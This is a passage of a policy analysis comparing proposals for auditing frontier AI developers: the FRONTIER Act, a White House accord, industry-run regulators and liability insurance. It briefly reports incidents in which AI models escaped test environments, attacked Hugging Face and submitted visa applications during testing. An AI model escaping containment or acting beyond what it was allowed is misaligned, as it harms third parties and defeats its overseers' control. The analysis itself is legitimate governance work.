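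*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, also objects that nothing in the bill ties pre-emption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency requirements, the ban on state laws might survive. The post suggests a one-sentence amendment to prevent this.

### What changed from the June draft

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It ran to 269 pages and also covered jobs, cyber security and research (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The table compares the draft's main provisions on IVOs and state law with those of the July bill.

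| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Money for the licensing body | $100 million a year authorised for 2027 to 2029, plus fees from IVOs and large developers | None authorised; fees cover only the cost of registering developers |
| Who needs an IVO | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and development spending of at least $10 billion, over three years |
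| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Developers' duties on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks |
| How long pre-emption lasts | Three years | No end date |

The June draft would have displaced more state law, though only for three years. A group of House Democrats working on AI rejected it within hours, and King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against its pre-emption clause. The narrower July version won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written", described the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

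The change made less difference for state audit laws, since auditing is one of the three areas the July bill still covers. The July bill also made pre-emption permanent. Under the June draft, pre-emption and the IVO rules would both have expired after three years, so Congress would have had to reconsider them together.

The July bill also dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a ban on punishing employees or contractors who report violations of federal AI law, with double back pay for those who suffer retaliation. That protection would have helped auditors, because employees may know about problems missing from the company's records.

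### An office without a budget

The June draft would have made CAISI the licensing body. According to LawAI, the draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and given it a partly regulatory role. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI. It creates the Under Secretary's job in a single line of its definitions and lets the Commerce Secretary fill it without Senate confirmation.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, argues that the office would be unprepared and underpowered. The bill gives it no budget and no special hiring powers. Yet within 180 days of enactment, the office would have to issue minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, rules for licensing IVOs and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant. It would also have to set up confidential systems for reporting incidents and risks. The Commerce Secretary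 would first have to find someone to run the office, and that person would then have to recruit staff.

The missing $100 million matters less than it may seem, because the June draft would have authorised the money without appropriating it. The missing hiring powers may be harder to replace. The draft would have let CAISI pay technical experts above the ordinary federal scale, and the Under Secretary would need similar experts to judge whether an IVO's methods were sound.

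The duty to hire an IVO starts only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take on clients, so a slow office would delay the strongest part of the law. If the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, no developer would have to hire one. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, the office issued its rules in July, and the first IVO received its licence in January 2028, Meridian would have until January 2029 to hire one. Its first assessment might not arrive until that summer.

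Congress could fix much of this by giving the office a budget and the hiring powers from the June draft. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, and thinks it could develop tests for IVOs and officials to use without becoming a regulator. Those tests would reduce the Under Secretary's technical work, but the office would still need someone who could tell a good application from a bad one.

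### The case for passing it

King's main argument for the bill is that it doesn't write today's safety tests into law. Those tests may soon be obsolete, and the best place to control risk may eventually be somewhere other than the model. IVOs could change their methods without waiting for Congress. Andrew Freedman of Fathom similarly argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can.

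This argument is persuasive, especially since some of Anthropic's tests of automated AI research were no longer very informative by August. The bill's broad standard, that a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, would still make sense after several generations of tests, but it gives an IVO very little guidance on what to accept. Two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments would have to narrow the difference.

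King also expects competition to attract skilled people from AI companies, insurers and government institutes. He argues that developers will avoid IVOs that are slow, incompetent or expensive. They may well do so, but that would encourage IVOs to be quick and cheap, not strict. King relies on the threat of losing a licence to keep IVOs rigorous, so the weakness of the licensing office is a more serious problem for his case than he acknowledges.

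Fathom says the bill would hold IVOs accountable for how well their work performs in practice. Catastrophes are too rare to test this well, but the bill's supplementary reports, extra assessments and access to supporting records would give the government other ways to identify a poor IVO, if it had the staff to review the material.

Even with these faults, the bill would give outsiders a legal right to examine the largest developers and a duty to report to the government and the developer at the same time. These two provisions are the best arguments for the bill, and both would be valuable even if the market for IVOs turned out less competitive than King and Fathom hope.

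### Where the bill stands

The House referred the bill to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's September record, *US HB9925* (2026), lists no further action. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described the chance of any AI safety law passing before the November election as possibly remote. The bill was still not law in early December.

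Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, had pushed for a committee to debate and amend the FRONTIER Act in September. According to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, he wanted to add explicit rules on how companies must contain models during testing, because of the attack on Hugging Face. The bill already assumes that outside assessors will check containment. Detailed rules would conflict with King's argument for keeping technical standards out of the statute. A general duty to contain models, with the methods left to IVOs and the Under Secretary, would be more consistent with the bill's approach.

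Other proposed changes include King's new thresholds, Fathom's earlier powers for government and a requirement that developers carry insurance. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it has not passed the bill by then, alone or as part of a larger one, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

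## What have the developers agreed with the White House?

On 29 September 2026, while the FRONTIER Act was in committee, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised President Trump that they would voluntarily hire outside auditors. In December they agreed to do so by the end of the year, long before California has to publish its criteria for IVOs. But the accord lets each developer decide who its auditor is, what the auditor sees and what happens to the findings.

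### The text

Trump published the accord on Truth Social, his social media site. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Trump prefers the term and on the same day ordered federal agencies to use it, which is presumably why CAISI changed its name.

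Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or paraphrases most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
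2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

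The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time".

The wording about hacking followed a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their test environments. OpenAI's case also suggests why the second and fourth layers could matter. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models attacked Hugging Face. Under the accord, employees with such concerns should be able to reach the board without going through the executives who overruled them.

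The third layer is close to a compliance audit. If Meridian had signed too, its auditor would check whether its controls worked as designed, not whether the design was good enough.

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, one of the companies that will be audited, pitched the accord at a White House state dinner and then drafted it, according to reports described in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). He began thinking about it at that dinner, the week before the signing, a source told Semafor for *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). The short time may partly explain why the accord contains so few rules for the audits.

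Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, though they may not have refused to. Both develop their own AI models, so the accord does not cover every large American developer.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump said at first that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is one of three vice-chairs.

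The Force had to start by reconciling what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) called "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". It also had to respond to an incident before it had formally adopted its charter. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that this prompted the Force's first "action".

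By mid-October the Force was telling AI companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). None of the accord's four layers includes a duty to report incidents to the government, so the Force was already asking for more than the companies had agreed to. This could help officials respond to new problems without renegotiating the text, but it also means a company cannot tell from the accord what the government expects of it.

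### The December deadlines

The September text set no dates. On 3 December the Force's leaders met representatives of the six companies and agreed some. Semafor reported them first, in an article that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes and that calls the accord "nonbinding". The White House published its own statement that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the commitments:

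| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim, not a firm commitment) |

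The developers will hire auditors a month before they adopt standards for the controls the auditors are meant to check, and no date is set for finishing the audits. Meridian could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined anything if it hired the auditor on 31 December, adopted its minimum standards on the morning of 31 January and held the board meeting that afternoon.

The board's first review is therefore likely to depend mainly on reports from the company's own staff. This would matter less if the companies also set a date for the first outside report, perhaps six months after the standards take effect. One advantage of the staggered dates is that an auditor hired early could comment on the standards while the company was still writing them. But the auditor would then be assessing controls it had helped to design, which is a conflict of interest.

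### What the accord leaves open

The accord is easiest to judge alongside Illinois's SB 315, which is already law, and the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill. Both cover the same aspects of an audit. The last column covers only the very largest developers, which would need a licensed IVO.

| | White House accord | Illinois, SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies as an auditor? | Any "independent" auditor or evaluator, with no definition | Anyone the developer chooses who follows accepted auditing standards | An IVO with a federal licence |
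| What may the auditor see? | No rule | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Unredacted records, computer systems and staff |
| By what standard does it judge? | Whether the controls operate as intended | The law and the developer's own framework | Whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |
| Who reads the report? | A committee of the developer's board | Two state offices in full; the public gets a summary | The government in full; the public gets a redacted copy |
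| When is it due? | No date | Every year | At least every six months |
| What follows a failure? | The board committee makes sure the company fixes it | Small fines for breaking the law | A published response, and large fines for refusing access or not responding |

The accord has no rule on access, so Meridian and its auditor would agree on access in their contract. An auditor that read Meridian's description of its controls and ran a few tests could satisfy the accord. This would provide, at best, the lowest level of assurance on the scale Brundage and colleagues propose. The same auditor would not meet the requirements in Illinois if it had not asked for the records it needed.

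A bigger problem may be that the text entitles only the company's directors to read the auditor's report. According to the text, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but even the Super Intelligence Force has no stated right to read the report. The Force could confirm that Meridian had hired an auditor without learning that the auditor had found Meridian's monitoring useless. Companies can still allow the reports to be published, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with METR's, but a company with a bad report has the most reason to keep it private.

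Reporting bad news to a board committee makes sense because directors can overrule executives. This safeguard is weaker at a company whose founder controls most of the shareholders' votes and can replace directors who cause trouble. If the committee does nothing, the accord provides no further step. Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, and Trump called it "morally binding".

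Other laws might fill part of the gap. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken public promises as deception. In principle, it could pursue a signatory that announced an audit and never had one. The FTC's chairman now helps run the accord, so he would know about the breach but might not want to draw attention to the accord's failure.

Developers could also face private lawsuits. OpenAI already faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, and the accord gives developers no safe harbour. As under the FRONTIER Act, a warning that Meridian ignored could count against it in court. That gives Meridian a reason to fix its faults, but also a reason to hire an auditor who will not look for them. A minimum scope for audits would rule out hiring such an auditor.

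### Who counts as an auditor?

Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, welcomes the accord in an article for Fortune but objects that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She calls this gap a "giant loophole" in the headline. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree a scope so narrow that it excluded the main risks, and still publish a favourable result.

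Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the quality of the work. She also wants reports to state what the assessor left out. She has a commercial interest in these rules because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Rules that favoured accredited firms would probably bring Schellman business and could exclude smaller specialists.

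Desai's criticism is still correct, since anyone can check that the accord lacks these definitions. Her remedies need more care, because accreditation shows that a firm follows recognised procedures, and none exist yet for the hardest questions about frontier models. She partly accepts this, saying that technical evaluators understand how models behave and professional auditors understand controls and evidence, but neither skill alone qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system.

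Desai points to one attempt to combine these skills. The American accountants' institute, AICPA, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are offering SOC 2 examinations, which assess a company's security and related controls, alongside quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This could give auditors under the accord a method for part of the first layer, but it was not designed to judge whether a developer has catastrophic risks under control.

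Some signatories may already have a suitable auditor. OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, came after the accord but before the December deadlines. The accord calls for companies to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, and those agreements might satisfy that wording. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says instead that they will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". It is unclear whether a developer could be said to have hired METR, which refuses payment from AI companies, and it would be perverse if the deadline pushed developers away from an evaluator for that reason.

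The phrase "monitor model safety" also suggests a different job from the one in the accord. An auditor that assesses whether controls work might visit once a year, whereas one that monitors safety would need to see new models and incidents as they appeared. The companies could clarify this by publishing the scope of each contract when they name the auditor.

### The administration's case

Trump mainly argues that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to regulate. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. He said developers understood they had to police themselves, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused AI. His vice president also said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order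 and industry accord* (2026).

Any regulator would struggle with the complexity of the models, as Hadfield and Clark also argue. But the accord's third layer requires outsiders to do what Trump says is very hard. A private auditor that can examine Meridian's controls at Meridian's invitation could also do so under a law. The FBI would be little help with an accident like the one at Hugging Face, where no criminal had told the models to attack.

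Speed is a much better argument for a voluntary accord. The companies signed a text about a week after the idea came up at a dinner, and they had dates for hiring auditors in a little over two months. Congress has had longer than that and has not debated the FRONTIER Act in committee. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". A voluntary accord is also easier to revise than a statute if the first audits turn out badly.

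Supporters can add that the accord is only a first step, as Zuckerberg himself said ("this is a start"). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step but said that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center was far more critical, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

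The accord could prepare the way for a law, since it would give several auditors experience inside frontier developers and show legislators which questions they need to settle. It could also delay a law, because companies that have hired auditors can argue that Congress no longer needs to act. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap and says that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

"Voluntary" may not be quite the right word either. The government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, and fear of another such order may do more than anything in the accord to make companies keep their promises. But a company cannot predict whether the government will respond to a breach by doing nothing or by switching off its best model.

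## Would an industry-run regulator or mandatory insurance work better?

The White House accord, Illinois's audit law and the FRONTIER Act all let a developer choose its own auditor. Two rival proposals would also rely on private experts but give them different incentives. Thomas would put every frontier developer under a single regulator run largely by the industry, so that no developer could choose a lenient one. Weil would make developers buy liability insurance, so that the insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk.

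### One regulator for the whole industry

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government supervisor. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees securities brokers. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must join FINRA and pay its fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the power grid and horse racing.

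Under an SRO, Meridian could not threaten to switch auditors after a harsh report. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* emphasises that an SRO could also pay its staff well without asking Congress for money every year. But the government can revoke one IVO's licence and leave the others working, whereas it could hardly close the only regulator. A single regulator would also lose the variety of methods that Hadfield and Clark wanted competition to produce. If its tests missed a way of extracting help with biological weapons, they would miss it in every developer's models.

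### Thomas's design

Thomas published the most detailed plan for an industry-run regulator in July 2026. Any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. The supervising agency would update that threshold, because existing members might set it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

The SRO's board would have two or three more independent governors than industry ones. (FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.) Members would elect the industry governors jointly, so a large developer could not appoint its own. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

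A new governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but this rule would let half of the industry governors block a candidate for being too strict. Letting the independent governors choose their own successors, subject to the supervisor's veto, would be safer.

The SRO's technical staff would draft the rules, which would need the supervisor's approval to take effect. Thomas expects that an SRO under no pressure would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. He would therefore let the supervisor request a rule on a specific subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the supervisor could have given the SRO three months to propose rules on containing models during tests.

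Other SRO staff would audit developers' work, from choosing training data to monitoring released models. A model would have to pass safety tests even if the developer used it only internally, so this requirement would apply to Tessera, the imaginary company that escapes most of the FRONTIER Act. The SRO would impose lighter penalties such as extra testing and leave large fines and suspensions mostly to the supervisor.

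Thomas expects developers to want their rivals examined, because any given rule costs some companies more than others. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk suggested in September that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models. That arrangement could benefit from the same rivalry. But rivalry helps only where developers' interests differ. If a rule is expensive for all of them, they all have a reason to want it weak.

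Companies that supply computing power would fund the SRO through a levy and pass the cost on to their customers. The statute would set minimum and maximum rates. If customers spent a hypothetical $500 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.05% would raise $250 million, 25 times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. Thomas argues that a levy would give any one developer less influence over the budget than membership fees would. The effect may be smaller than he hopes, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon supply a large share of the computing power and also develop AI models.

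Thomas would build the supervising agency from CAISI's testing staff, so his plan depends on an office that had little money and, by November, no permanent leader. Weil's objection that a weak government cannot police private assessors also applies to SROs. An SRO's staff would not fear losing a client, but developers would still have seats on its board, and a weak supervisor could do little if the SRO's rules were too lax.

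### What came of the plans

Thomas first proposed an SRO in April. Google adopted the idea in June in its white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which calls for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. FARO's board would include independent directors, though Google does not say they should be a majority.

The audits Google proposes would be weaker than those in Thomas's plan. Once a year, professional audit firms would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, moving on to substantive standards once the FARO had some. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, so they might miss the kind of gap that the Hugging Face investigators found in OpenAI's data. The developer could respond to the findings before the auditors finished their report, which would go confidentially to the FARO. An article in Tech Policy Press argues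 that Google was also helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a personal case in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* for a standards body with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write some that developers had never seen, so that they could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger justified one.

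Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised Hassabis' proposal, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei favoured a stronger body, a federal agency modelled on the FAA that could block releases from its first day. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have his proposed body running before the end of the year.

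The administration briefly seemed likely to help. Three days after the essay, as Nguyen and colleagues recount, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the new regulator would report to the SEC. President Trump had not yet reviewed it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Claims Journal (2026) noted that it was also unclear how the regulator would assess models or who would fund it. Thomas thought the SEC a poor choice of supervisor because, despite its long experience with SROs, it has no staff equipped to judge cyber or biological threats.

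Officials drafted an executive order to create an SRO, but it stalled, according to the title of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Accounts of Zuckerberg's part differ. Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) states that he reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which relies on a White House official's account of an August phone call, reports that he did not ask Trump to drop the plan but argued that the regulator's appointees should share the president's light-touch approach. Either way, the industry was divided, and a regulator that companies must join is hard to create when a major company objects.

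Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then tried to set up a body themselves. They had begun talking before Amodei publicly called in September for coordination on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. By late September they had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that SAFA would have no government oversight and that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers.

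*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan by 李, reports that SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. Its organisers had not decided whether it should test models itself. They did not expect its first assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open-weight models. Possible scientific advisers included Barnes of METR and Christiano, the OpenAI foundation director whose ties to an investigator had caused controversy. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list.

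SAFA would lack the supervisor and the membership required by law that Thomas relies on to prevent capture. Three developers would help decide who is qualified to audit them, and a company that disliked the rules could leave. Brundage and colleagues also wanted a body to oversee auditors, but they wanted it to follow government-approved standards.

Cooperation between competitors also raises antitrust problems. Thomas proposes that Congress create an exception for safety work. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". A narrow exception that required officials to attend meetings and minutes to be published would let developers compare safety methods without giving them a pretext to agree on prices or exclude rivals.

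By early December the three companies had not announced SAFA's launch, but all three had signed the White House accord, which commits them to much less. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills, each of which would instead create a regulator inside the Commerce Department. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on IVOs, while the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. None would override stronger state laws, so the revised FRONTIER Act fixes one of the main faults of its July version.

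### FINRA's own record

FINRA's history justifies some of the fear of capture. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which later became FINRA, was supposed to police those dealers. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to do so and found that dealers had too much influence over it.

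The NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement, and to give at least half of its board seats to people from outside the industry. FINRA's public governors are therefore partly a remedy for an earlier case of capture. Academics exposed the problem using public price data, and a strong supervisor made the NASD correct it. Frontier AI lacks both advantages, since most of the evidence is secret and CAISI is weak.

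FINRA has also missed large frauds. A review its board commissioned in 2009 found that it had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's fraudulent certificates of deposit from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Its staff had doubted whether the certificates fell within its remit. But the SEC, a government agency, failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud despite several detailed complaints over 16 years. These failures are evidence against relying on any single regulator, but only weak evidence that industry-run regulators are worse.

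FINRA can punish prominent members. In 2021 it ordered the brokerage Robinhood to pay about $70 million for misleading customers and for system failures, among other things. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk angering one of them. An SRO for frontier AI might have five or ten, and each would be important to its budget, its technical committees and its standing in Washington. Capture is therefore a greater danger in AI than in broking, even with Thomas's independent majority.

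A FINRA-like regulator also faces a legal problem. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026), Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Courts have not gone that far, but they limit how much government power a private body can exercise. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Thomas's design partly addresses this, since the supervisor must approve every rule and can hear appeals. But the more an industry-run AI regulator has to wait for government approval, the less it gains in speed over a government agency.

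### Making the assessor pay

Weil would replace the IVO with an insurer. The law would require each frontier developer to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance, and the insurer would pay if the developer had to compensate people it had harmed. The insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the customer if it charged too much. It could make safety measures a condition of cover and keep checking them throughout the policy. It could employ the same specialists as an IVO, or hire an independent firm that would answer to the insurer rather than to Meridian.

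Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the private certifier whose mark appears on billions of products. Weil thinks UL's history supports his view instead. UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who would have to pay for damage from electrical fires. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, which looks like the conflict of interest that worries critics of IVOs. Weil argues that this arrangement works for household products because a faulty toaster usually harms the person who bought it, so buyers want a mark they can trust. Frontier AI lacks that check because it can harm people who never bought it.

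Weil prefers the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), because cars can also injure strangers. Nearly every American state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, so insurers pay when their customers injure pedestrians. Insurers fund the IIHS to rate how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. They have a reason to care about the safety of pedestrians as well as drivers, even though a driver might not pay extra to protect a pedestrian.

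These are good precedents for harms that happen often. Fires and car crashes were common enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked. Frontier AI has a much shorter record, and Ball observed that insurers avoid AI because nobody can model its risks. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and cyberattacks before they had much data, by charging more where they were uncertain. A developer could then lower its premium by making its systems easier to examine. Policies would last a year, and a big change such as a new frontier training run would trigger a new assessment.

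Competition could still reward leniency. Meridian would look for the cheapest policy, which might come from the insurer that most underestimated the risk. If losses were rare, that insurer might collect premiums for many years before learning its mistake. The American insurance group AIG had its own money at stake when it sold protection against defaults on mortgage securities before 2008, but it badly misjudged the danger and needed a government rescue.

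Insurance also covers only what the developer legally owes. If courts decided that Meridian was not responsible for a criminal's misuse of its model, its insurer would pay nothing and would have little reason to prevent such misuse. The draft SAFE AI Act would remove some of the uncertainty about liability for accidents by making developers liable for unintended actions by their models against other people. Weil's scheme needs a liability rule of that kind and would work badly alongside a safe harbour.

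### Two losses and one premium

An example with invented figures shows how much the effect of insurance depends on the size of the loss. Each year Meridian has a 2% chance of causing $2 billion of damage, perhaps because its agents corrupt hospital records, and a 0.1% chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. Its insurer can pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt.

| | $2 billion loss | $2 trillion loss |
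|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average harm per year | $40 million | $2 billion |
| Most that the insurer can pay | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Average cost to the insurer per year | $40 million | $10 million |

The insurer would charge about $50 million a year, plus its expenses and profit. That premium reflects all of the smaller loss but only 0.5% of the larger one, even though the larger one does 50 times as much harm on average.

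Suppose a new safeguard cost $100 million a year and halved the chance of the catastrophe. On average, it would prevent $1 billion of harm a year but save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would not offer Meridian a large enough discount to pay for it. The insurer would also be slow to discover that it had misjudged the risk. If the true chance were 1% a year, ten times the insurer's estimate, there would still be a 90% chance of a decade passing without a catastrophe.

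Weil accepts that premiums cannot reflect the worst risks, citing an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. But he argues that many precautions, such as stronger containment and better protection against model theft, reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses. In the example, a containment system that halved both chances would save the insurer $25 million a year. The insurer might insist on it at a cost of $20 million, but not at $100 million. Weil's argument therefore holds only for cheap precautions, and insurers may not require more expensive ones that would still be worth buying.

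For catastrophes, he would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and let courts award punitive damages after a near miss. He would keep targeted public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. His own objection to IVOs then applies to his scheme too. The government could leave ordinary risks to insurers and monitor only the insurers' finances, but it would still need AI experts for the catastrophic risks that are the main reason for regulating frontier developers.

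### The nuclear precedent

Weil's model for sharing the largest losses is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents. Private insurers initially offered $60 million of cover per plant, the government promised another $500 million, and the act capped the industry's liability for an accident at the total. Insurers therefore priced only a small part of a potential disaster, though Weil cites the act as proof that they can price one that has never happened.

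Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a charge on the whole industry. As of 2024, each site carried $500 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more, the owners of every US reactor would have to pay up to about $166 million per reactor. Together the two layers provided about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any further losses. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion, including the clean-up of the plant.

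Weil would copy the shared charge without the cap on liability. Nuclear companies wanted a cap before they would build reactors, whereas AI developers are already building frontier models without one, so Congress has less reason to offer it. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors to share the cost. If five developers each had to pay up to $20 billion after a catastrophe, they would raise at most $100 billion, or 5% of the $2 trillion loss in the example. The government could cover more, as it does for terrorism under a programme capped at $100 billion a year, but taxpayers would then bear losses that the developers had caused.

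A shared charge might do more good before an accident than after one, because each developer would have a reason to care how safely its rivals worked. The nuclear industry developed a similar concern after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when power companies feared that another operator's mistake could shut them all down. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates members' plants, and the industry's mutual insurer takes account of those ratings. The institute works alongside a government regulator with its own inspectors. An AI industry body would have more reason to be strict if its members shared the cost of each other's accidents, but neither Google nor Thomas proposes this.

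### Who suffers when an assessment is wrong?

Suppose an assessor passes Meridian's model and the model then causes serious harm. The table compares the consequences if the assessor is an IVO under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Thomas's SRO, or Weil's insurer.

| | Competing IVOs | Single industry body | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
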